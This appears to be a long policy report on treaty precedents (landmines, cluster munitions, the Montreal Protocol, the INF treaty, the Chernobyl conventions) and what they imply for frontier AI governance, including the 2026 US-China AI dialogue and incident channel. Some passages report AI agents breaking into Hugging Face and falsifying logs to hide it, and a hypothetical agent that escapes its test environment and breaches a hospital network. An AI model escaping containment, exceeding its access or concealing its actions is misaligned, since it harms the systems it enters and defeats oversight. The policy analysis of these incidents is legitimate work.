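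The clearest sign that the cluster munitions treaty influenced an outsider is that Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapon. It cited weak orders and the political climate. Yet the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions heavily. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, before it left the landmine ban.

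Members of the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions also stayed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, opposed it because they feared it would make the remaining weapons look acceptable. They protected their standard, but gave up some limits on the countries that held most of the world's stock.

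Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took it to a vote in the UN General Assembly after consensus failed. The treaty requires governments to assess the risk that weapons they export will be used to commit serious abuses, and to refuse some sales. The UN conference negotiating it could adopt it only by consensus, and on 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China, India and Russia were among the 23 states that abstained. The vote came quickly because negotiators had already finished the text and only three states openly opposed it.

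The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty and signed it, but the Senate never approved it, and President Trump withdrew the signature in 2019. The treaty would have required little change in the United States, which already had its own licensing rules. Russia and India also remain outside the treaty. China joined in 2020, which is a clear change of position but weak evidence of a change in what it exports.

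An Assembly vote on autonomous weapons would meet heavier opposition, since the United States and Russia both voted against the October 2026 resolution. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty shows the likely result when every state that has a weapon stays away. Although 122 states voted for the text, no nuclear-armed state has joined, and there is little sign that any has cut its arsenal because of the treaty.

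### When a smaller group is enough

A small treaty can work if its members control most of the activity, if outsiders gain little by staying out, or if staying out puts them at a disadvantage. The landmine treaty partly met the first condition, because dozens of countries owned mines and each new member destroyed its own stock regardless of what the United States did.

Pollution treaties are harder, because outsiders enjoy cleaner air without cutting their own pollution. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that trade measures helped the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer overcome this problem. In an invented example, each of 20 identical countries can cut a pollutant at a cost of 5.5, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. The table shows what members and outsiders receive, first with ordinary trade and then if members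 refuse to trade with outsiders. Each broken trading link costs both countries 1.

| Members | Member, normal trade | Outsider, normal trade | Member, trade ban | Outsider, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | −13.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 12 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 13 | 7.5 | 13 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 19 | 13.5 | 19 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 14.5 | none left | 14.5 | none left |

With normal trade, the treaty stops growing at six members. Those six stay because the treaty would no longer be worthwhile if one of them left. A seventh country would give up 5.5 to make a cut that brings it only 1, so it stays out, even though all 20 countries would be better off if they all joined.

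The trade ban changes this once enough countries have joined. A country would lose by becoming the twelfth member, going from 0 to −1.5, but joining as the thirteenth brings 0.5, and each later entrant gains more. With fewer than 13 members, the ban would only hurt the members themselves, so such a treaty also needs a clause that delays its obligations until enough countries have joined.

The Montreal Protocol set a threshold for taking effect and restricted trade with non-members. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together used two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals in 1986. A year after it took effect, members had to stop importing those chemicals from non-members. Later rules stopped exports to non-members and imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it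 met the protocol's limits.

South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars and had started making its own CFCs, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. The threat of lost trade probably influenced it, but developing countries also had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to the fund.

The threat was believable because carrying it out would have cost members little. The ban covered a narrow group of goods, and substitutes were being developed. Members also had a reason to impose the ban, because without it manufacturers could have moved to non-member countries and sold the same chemicals back to members.

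### The holdouts in frontier AI

A frontier AI treaty among the willing would start from a much weaker position, because the likely holdouts are the main developers. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. If every other country stopped training large models, about 90% of that capacity would be unaffected.

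Willing states would also find it hard to penalize countries for staying out. They would resemble the six members in the example who lose more from their own trade ban than they gain from the treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal for an international body that would certify whether each country enforces common AI standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues think this could be a powerful incentive for other states if the United States and China adopted it. It would be a much weaker incentive for the United States and China themselves.

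The number of members matters less, though, if one of them controls something the developers cannot easily replace.

### What states without leading laboratories control

Chip-making equipment is the strongest candidate. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines' mirrors come from Germany, and Japanese firms supply other tools and chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory attached to them. If these suppliers acted together, they could slow the expansion of computing power in any country, including the United States.

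They have already used much of this power on behalf of the United States. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so under a new treaty the suppliers could threaten China only with smaller losses, such as older machines and repairs. Using the same power against the United States would be far more dangerous, because ASML's light sources come from California, the US government claims authority over foreign products that use American technology, and most of the suppliers depend on American military protection. Japan and South Korea have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, which Chatham House describes as built on shared economic interests. Any embargo would also take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working.

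Governments with large markets can also influence developers abroad. The European Union can refuse to admit an AI product that breaks its rules, wherever it was trained, so companies that want European customers have a reason to comply. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. However, the Chatham House paper finds that other countries have not copied the EU's AI rules as they copied some earlier ones, and that fear of an American backlash has helped make the EU more cautious. Closing a market would also not affect models that a government trains for its own army or that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

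Countries can also set conditions for the data centres they host. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that governments require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use, which a host could do without any treaty. A host could go further and admit inspectors. But countries compete for AI investment, so a host that acts alone may lose the project to a neighbour. A joint rule among hosts would reduce that risk, and a treaty could provide one even without the United States or China. The rule would still not cover data centres inside those two countries, where most of the capacity is.

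These forms of influence seem better suited to getting information from developers than to restraining them. A developer might accept a reporting rule to keep a customer or a building site, but it is much less likely to give up its most capable system for either, especially if its government regards that system as a military asset.

### A treaty that waits for its key members

Willing states could also sign a treaty whose duties start only when enough key states have joined. A government could then promise to limit its laboratories without the risk of having to do so alone. A country with no leading laboratory would give up almost nothing by signing, so its signature would be weak evidence of its resolve. A signature from the United States or China would matter most, because the signer could then say that only the other's refusal kept the limits from applying.

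(Scholefield and colleagues use "conditional" for something else. In their treaty, members would pause a model's development if national AI safety institutes judged its risk unacceptable. They write that the United States and China would have to join for it to be effective. A treaty could contain both conditions.)

The wording of the condition decides who has a veto. Epoch's rough figures show how this would work for a share of the world's computing power:

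- At two-thirds, the treaty could not start without the United States, but the United States could meet the condition alone.
- At 80%, it would still need the United States, but could start without China.
- Above 85%, it would need both.

A government that fears restraining itself while its rival carries on should insist on the last version, or on naming both countries. But either country could then prevent the duties from ever taking effect. The 1996 comprehensive nuclear test ban has this problem because it requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

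Even so, the treaty's supporters set up a commission that built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities are now in place, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Members of an AI treaty could likewise start identifying the customers of cloud companies and recognising one another's safety tests before the missing powers join and the treaty's limits on training take effect.

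### Preparing for members who may never come

Critics can fairly object that a group without the United States or China would limit very little, and the nuclear ban treaty supports this objection. The group's likely members might also disagree, since many of them put access to AI first, as Wilkinson and colleagues noted.

The best argument for going ahead without the holdouts is that willing states can prepare a text and standards for later use, in case a crisis or a change of government makes one of the powers willing to join. A finished text saves time. The Arms Trade Treaty went to a vote five days after it was vetoed, but the main exporters had taken part in the conference that produced its text. The states that negotiated the landmine treaty refused American demands, with good reason, because an exception for Korea would have invited others. Three decades later, the United States is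 still outside the treaty. A group preparing an AI treaty for later American or Chinese signature therefore has to know which terms those governments could accept. It could invite both as observers without giving them a veto, and put the numbers most likely to become outdated in annexes.

Willing states may find it easier to prepare standards than the text of an agreement. Britain, whose best-known AI laboratory belongs to Google, has built a public institute that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with its American counterpart, as Scholefield and colleagues describe. The companies gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it, so a group that relied on such tests would need other ways to practise. It could start by testing Chinese models, since Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models and the group would not need permission to use them.

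## What did the United States and China agree in 2026, and what did they leave out?

In 2026 the United States and China, the two main developers of frontier AI, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. Both governments published those two points. A further promise, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is known only from an interview with one American official.

### From Geneva to Washington

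The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment, and an official Chinese summary included it too, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither country had announced a plan to let a machine make that decision, so the commitment probably changed little at the time.

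Talks resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese spokesman answering a question at a press briefing said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The weeks before Xi's return visit were tense. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American systems. The same day, Bessent warned that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Before the visit Trump also rejected a call by the heads of several AI companies to slow development (Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*).

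Officials nevertheless discussed AI during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's Commerce Ministry counts this as the first session of the new dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own list of results.

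### The two accounts side by side

| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | White House: humans keep control of any decision to use them | Official summary: the same |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | AI dialogue on risks and benefits, meeting next in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
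| Safety, November 2026 | Trump in an interview: some guardrails are good | Xi: coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent in an interview: humans take part in major ones | No matching statement reported |

The two countries' September lists differ only in what they call the technology. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", or SI. China's Foreign Ministry did not confirm this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept its own term. In its account of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, the ministry used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

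Many researchers would not apply the two names to the same systems, because they reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could therefore claim that the system involved was not capable enough to be covered. The governments could prevent this by listing the systems and events that the channel covers, whatever each side calls them.

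### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The White House had not yet published its own account of the summit when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

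Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis, and that they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece. WGCU reported "joint guardrails", which suggests rules written by both countries. Trump's account is weaker, because two leaders can agree that guardrails are good without planning to build any together.

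Bessent made his statement about military decisions in a CNBC interview on 20 November, after he returned from China. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's automatic defence against missiles might break the first rule but not the second. He also did not say what involvement means. An officer could approve each strike, or could set a system's task in the morning and leave it to choose targets all day.

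The understanding may well be real, since it fits Xi's general call for human control and the topic Bessent had announced ten days earlier. But the 2024 nuclear commitment, which covers less, is firmer because each government put it in writing. Trump, Xi and Putin had an obvious chance to repeat it in their joint declaration of 19 November, which promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no commitment on AI in that text.

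### The November session

The dialogue's next session was due by the end of November. People close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific problems in November, according to 玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) is a social-media account run by the Chinese state broadcaster, so its list of topics is a fair guide to what Beijing wanted to discuss. The list had three items:

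- a common scale for grading AI risks
- rules for reporting incidents
- a larger role for other countries in AI governance

Washington had published no agenda of its own when World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* compared the two sides' texts in October.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed the session for 27 November. Neither appears to have published a result by the end of the month, so it is unclear whether the officials met or what they agreed. This is weak evidence that the talks failed, because officials may need more than a few days to agree on a public account.

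### What an incident channel needs

The governments promised a channel without explaining what kind of incident would justify using it or what a notice would contain. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and it needs to receive the warning quickly. A 2025 California law gives large developers up to 15 days to report most types of serious incident to a state office, which is too slow for an intrusion in progress. Even an honest company may report late if its AI hides what it has done. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

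The governments then need to decide which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian data portal would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

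A threshold that leaves room for judgement invites silence. Suppose that an incident will turn serious with probability *q* and that a warning would then prevent harm *H*. The government that knows about the incident would suffer only a share *s* of that harm, and warning its rival costs it *k* in embarrassment and disclosed secrets. If it considers only its own interests, it will send a notice when

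*qsH* > *k*,

although the two countries together would gain from one whenever *qH* > *k*. With invented values of 100 for *H*, 20% for *s* and 5 for *k*, the government stays silent until the chance of serious harm passes 25%. A warning would already have been worthwhile at 5%.

Better protection for sensitive information would help by lowering *k*. If *k* fell from 5 to 2, the government would give notice at 10%. A factual trigger such as Triolo's would also help, because officials would no longer have to guess how serious an incident might become. But if agents stray into foreign systems every day, officials could miss urgent warnings among the trivial ones. The governments could require immediate notice when an intrusion is still under way or affects essential services, and report the rest monthly.

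Each side also needs to name an office that will answer calls. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Even then, a call may still go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but they have not explained how this would connect to the AI channel. The connection would matter if an incident affected nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of such an incident should reach both leaders quickly.

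Placing the AI dialogue under the trade negotiators also means it might stop if Beijing suspended the trade talks. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China has threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions. An incident channel with its own staff could keep working through a trade dispute, when the two sides would be most likely to misread an accident.

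### An agent enters a foreign network

A hypothetical incident shows how these arrangements would work together. An American company is testing an autonomous agent, which escapes from its test environment, rents a server in Singapore and enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. There it copies files and collects passwords.

Six hours later the hospital's technicians notice the traffic. They can see only a skilled intruder working through Singapore, and Chinese investigators would have good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service. The company discovers the escape at about the same time. If American law gives it 15 days to report, the Chinese government may respond to a supposed attack before American officials know about the escape. A one-hour deadline would still leave them time to act.

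Those officials must warn China at once if they apply Triolo's trigger, but they might wait if they apply Chan's, because no patient has been harmed.

Their first message can be short, but it should give the time of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used, what it has done so far and when the company expects to stop it. None of this reveals how the model works. It is harder to decide whether to describe the software flaw that let the agent in. The hospital needs that information to protect itself, but American hospitals may have the same flaw, and China could exploit it. The two governments could agree in advance that a first notice will recommend a temporary precaution, such as disconnecting one service, and that the details will follow once a fix exists.

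Beijing also has to decide whether to believe the message, since a government whose spies had just been discovered would also call the intrusion an accident. If the traffic stops when the message said it would, Beijing learns that the sender can end the operation but still doesn't know who started it. The company's logs could settle the question, though they might also expose its training methods. Past notices of smaller incidents would help by giving Chinese investigators real escapes to compare with this one. 玉渊谭天 similarly argues for a reporting system because, without a record of cases, nobody can learn how the risks develop.

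The roles could also be reversed, with an agent built on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It might run on a private computer in a third country, where no Chinese company could see it. Beijing would then have nothing to report, so a channel that carried only warnings would be useless. The governments would also need a way to ask each other questions, with a deadline for replying.

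### What they left out

The published points contain no limits on training and no inspections. 玉渊谭天 calls for rules on what should happen if a side fails to report an incident, but the September lists include no such rules.

They also did not agree on a definition of serious risk. According to 玉渊谭天, the two sides first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. Their interests may conflict here. Washington could want to include Chinese models that attackers use, while Beijing would probably prefer to talk about agents that escape from American companies.

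The agreement also leaves out chips. Trump did not mention them in his opening remarks at Shenzhen, and they were also absent from China's account of the meeting, CNA notes, though the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions that week. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. Trump suggested to Fox News that the United States might sell China the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Leaving chips out allowed the two sides to agree on a warning line without first settling their largest technology dispute, but it also meant the deal lacked the concession that Beijing would most likely want in return for reporting its training runs.

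In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is related, but learning about a good test does not oblige a company to run it.

### Why both sides could accept it

Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Earlier in November he had told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). A dialogue and a warning line meet that condition, because neither requires an American company to delay or change a product. They also gave him a response to the summer's AI incidents that did not require a new regulator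 or a vote in Congress.

Beijing gave up just as little. Nothing it published commits it to slow its developers or admit inspectors, and the dialogue gives China standing as one of the two countries that have to manage the technology. Beijing also had a reason to please Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials attribute the latest chip restrictions to divisions within his administration and need to preserve their relationship with him. Agreeing to a channel that Bessent had pressed for was a way to do that without giving up much.

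The two governments could also describe the same talks in opposite ways. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump can present the dialogue as a way to manage shared dangers without any global authority. The published wording supports either description because it does not address whether a global authority should have a role.

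That ambiguity will be hard to keep if the dialogue reaches 玉渊谭天's third topic, a larger role for other countries. American officials could accept briefings for governments whose networks an escaped AI agent might enter, but they would probably refuse anything that looked like a first step towards UN rules.

### The most the relationship can bear, or a start?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. In his view, the United States is ahead and doesn't want to give up its advantage, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up and doesn't want to make its disadvantage permanent.

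Other specialists see the same results as a beginning. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. In DigiChina's Stanford forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor counted building joint institutions among the May summit's most important achievements. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

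The record since 2024 gives the optimists little support. The Geneva talks did not grow into a lasting forum, and two years later the Chinese Commerce Ministry was again referring to a "first session". There was no known follow-up to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons about how either country would carry it out. In the two months after the September summit, neither government published a threshold for notices or named an office to receive them. But two months is a short time in diplomacy, and McGuire himself thinks the dialogue could build confidence and help each side understand the risks.

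The two views are also compatible, because the best agreement possible this year can still make a better one easier to reach later. The incident channel will provide the earliest evidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By then, their officials could agree on a threshold, exchange contact details and send a test message without conceding anything on chips or training. If they can't, McGuire may have overestimated how much the two governments can agree on.

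## When has waiting for political conditions to change paid off?

If McGuire is right that the September results are close to the most Washington and Beijing can accept, negotiators may do better to wait until their governments want more. Waiting helped produce the 1987 treaty that removed American and Soviet medium-range missiles. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two nuclear conventions within five months. In both cases, officials had useful texts ready before the politics changed.

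### What makes a conflict ripe

The best-known theory of timing in negotiation comes from the political scientist William Zartman. In *Ripeness* (2000), he argues that serious talks can begin only when two conditions are met. First, the parties must feel trapped in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful to both. Second, each must believe that a settlement is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one, even if neither knows what the terms would be. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps, because it shows how much worse things could get.

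Both conditions depend on what the parties believe, so an outsider's evidence of a stalemate has no effect until leaders accept it. In El Salvador, for example, rebels launched the largest offensive of the civil war in November 1989. They entered the capital but could not start a popular uprising, and the government's supporters saw that the army could not protect them. The UN mediator Alvaro de Soto, whom Zartman quotes, thought this battle made the conflict ripe.

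Some critics call the theory circular, because an analyst can label any moment ripe once talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness without knowing the outcome, such as casualty figures or leaders' statements that the fighting cannot go on. He accepts that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come. Experienced diplomats disagree about whether one has arrived. In June 1991 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, concluded after visiting Yugoslavia that the parties did not yet feel enough danger to talk seriously. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called that conclusion "a crucial misreading".

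Ripe moments for negotiation are easier to recognise afterwards, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5 of every 100 months in long conflicts are ripe, and that leaders complain of a damaging deadlock in 80% of the ripe months and 30% of the others. A historian studying successful negotiations will find such complaints in 80% of cases. But when a mediator hears them during a conflict, the chance that the moment is ripe is only about 12%.

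Zartman's reply is also incomplete. He accepts that parties sometimes open talks to rest their armies or satisfy outsiders, but he does not count these talks as serious negotiations. If an analyst decides which talks were serious only after seeing how they ended, the theory becomes circular again.

### The missile treaty of 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles there from 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva in November 1981. Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing intermediate-range missiles. The next summer the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would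 have left each side 75 launchers in Europe, but neither government accepted it. When the American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out.

By then, Soviet planners had known for years that they could not win a nuclear war in Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes studies from 1968 and 1972 that compared the army's plans with conditions on a radioactive battlefield. The plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that even 50 would be impossible and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. But Communist Party doctrine required war plans to end in victory, and the country's last three leaders before 1985 were too ill to change course.

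Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power helps to explain Moscow's later concessions but not its return to talks, which it agreed to in January 1985, two months before he took office. Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. His case fits well with research on Rhodesia's independence talks, cited by Zartman, which found that a new leader may recognise a stalemate where none had been seen before, even though the facts have not changed.

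Gorbachev also had a disarmament plan to work with. In the spring of 1985 the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had a few experts secretly draft a programme for abolishing all nuclear weapons. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the draft was nearly complete by midsummer, but the planners held it back until they thought the leadership would accept it, which was after Gorbachev met Reagan in November. In January 1986 Gorbachev published the programme, whose first stage would remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Some of the drafters had expected Washington to refuse and had mainly wanted to score a propaganda point. Gorbachev took the proposal seriously, and because his own generals had drafted it, he could hold them to deep cuts.

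At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union accepted most of the zero option and stopped asking to count British and French weapons. But it offered these concessions only as part of a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile shield. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Four months later Moscow separated the missiles from the rest of the package. A group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, had visited in early February and told Akhromeyev that progress was impossible while the issues stayed linked, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019). On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him in a memo to untie the package. Yakovlev argued mainly that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years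 left in office, so Moscow had to move soon if it wanted any treaty with him. Soviet scientists had also helped persuade the leadership that SDI was unlikely to work. The Politburo approved the change on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced it on 28 February.

A negotiating history released by the CIA lists an American draft treaty dated 4 March. Four days is very little time to write a treaty and get several departments to approve it, so American officials probably had much of the text ready.

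The negotiators still had much to do. Moscow agreed to stricter inspections than Washington had been willing to accept for itself. It also agreed to scrap 239 Oka missiles, although it said their range was only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Gorbachev and his foreign minister kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting where they made this concession, because the military opposed it. In August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, removed another obstacle by promising to give up West Germany's own Pershing missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under its terms, and the United States destroyed 846.

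### What waiting contributed

The delay produced a better deal. The 1982 compromise would have left missiles on both sides in Europe, whereas the 1987 treaty eliminated that whole class of missile. While the talks were stalled, the Soviet Union gained a leader who wanted an agreement, and its fear of SDI faded. American negotiators could not have brought about either change through the talks.

They could not have known that these changes would come, though. In ADST's *The INF Treaty Part II* (2016), part of a collection of diplomats' oral histories, an American participant recalled being confident that Moscow would have to separate the issues because linking them was doing it too much political damage. He was right, but people who waited for a change that never came are less likely to give interviews about it. Both sides also ran serious risks in the meantime, as the months around the 1983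 walkout were among the most dangerous of the Cold War.

Historians disagree about whether Western pressure helped. Gorbachev called the American Pershing II missiles "a gun pressed to our temple", which suggests that their deployment made the stalemate painful for Moscow. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had backfired because Moscow responded by preparing for a long confrontation. Zartman also recognises that pain can make a party more resistant. The two accounts may describe different stages, in which pressure first hardened the old leadership's position and later gave the new leadership a reason to settle.

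Yakovlev's memo also shows the risk of waiting too long. The Soviet Union gained from a change in its own leadership, then hurried because it expected a change in Washington, possibly for the worse. Gorbachev hoped the missile treaty would lead to a much larger one on strategic weapons in 1988, but that treaty took until 1991.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Other governments wanted a binding duty to warn of nuclear accidents. Gorbachev, whose initial silence had been embarrassing, called for an international warning system in a televised speech in May.

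The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body linked to the UN, had already published two sets of voluntary guidelines. One, from 1984, covered emergency help between countries. The other, from January 1985, listed which events a country should report to its neighbours and what information it should send. Government experts worked from these guidelines when they met in Vienna in July 1986, and they finished two draft conventions in four weeks. Governments adopted both on 26 September. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later.

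The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to give prompt notice of an accident that could spread significant radioactivity across a border. The notice must include the time, place and nature of the accident, and later messages must add what is known about its cause and the likely spread. A second convention sets out how countries can ask for and offer help.

Wilkinson and colleagues write that Chernobyl pushed governments to adopt binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. This is true of the conventions on warnings and assistance, which required little of governments and had texts ready. Neither convention made any country run safer reactors. Governments adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. The shock of the accident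 was the same for all three conventions, so it cannot explain why the third took eight years longer, and a better explanation is that the first two were already prepared and required little.

### The case for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, who think progress on AI may have to wait for a crisis, base their recommendations on cases like this. They argue that a crisis forces quick decisions and makes it harder for any one actor to block them. But attention soon fades, so the opportunity is brief, and governments tend to use whatever institutions and drafts they already have.

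Their example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, which gave their governments a shared reason to act. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers they needed. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, an existing forum of regulators became the stronger Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III standards required banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis too, but had little say in the new rules.

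The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a narrower effect. This malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, demanded payment to release them, and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but international rules hardly changed, because no international body had the authority or a procedure ready. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the attack with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals and similar services. That effect was probably small, since the UN norms they cite date from 2015.

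COVID-19 was a far larger shock, but governments' common response was weak. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of all excess deaths run from about 19 million to 36 million. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and followed very different policies at home. The World Health Organization could advise them but had no power to make them cooperate. The size of a disaster therefore does not reliably predict what governments will agree on afterwards.

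Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, if it hurts all the major powers, if the field has trusted experts and if a suitable institution already exists. The table applies some of these tests to their three cases, to Chernobyl and to the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

| Crisis | Who was harmed | What was ready | What governments agreed internationally |
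|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Many countries, unevenly | The IAEA and its guidelines | Conventions on warning and assistance within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All major economies | Central banks, regulators and earlier bank rules | Stricter bank standards and a stronger monitoring body |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Users in about 100 countries | Voluntary norms, but no body in charge | Very little |
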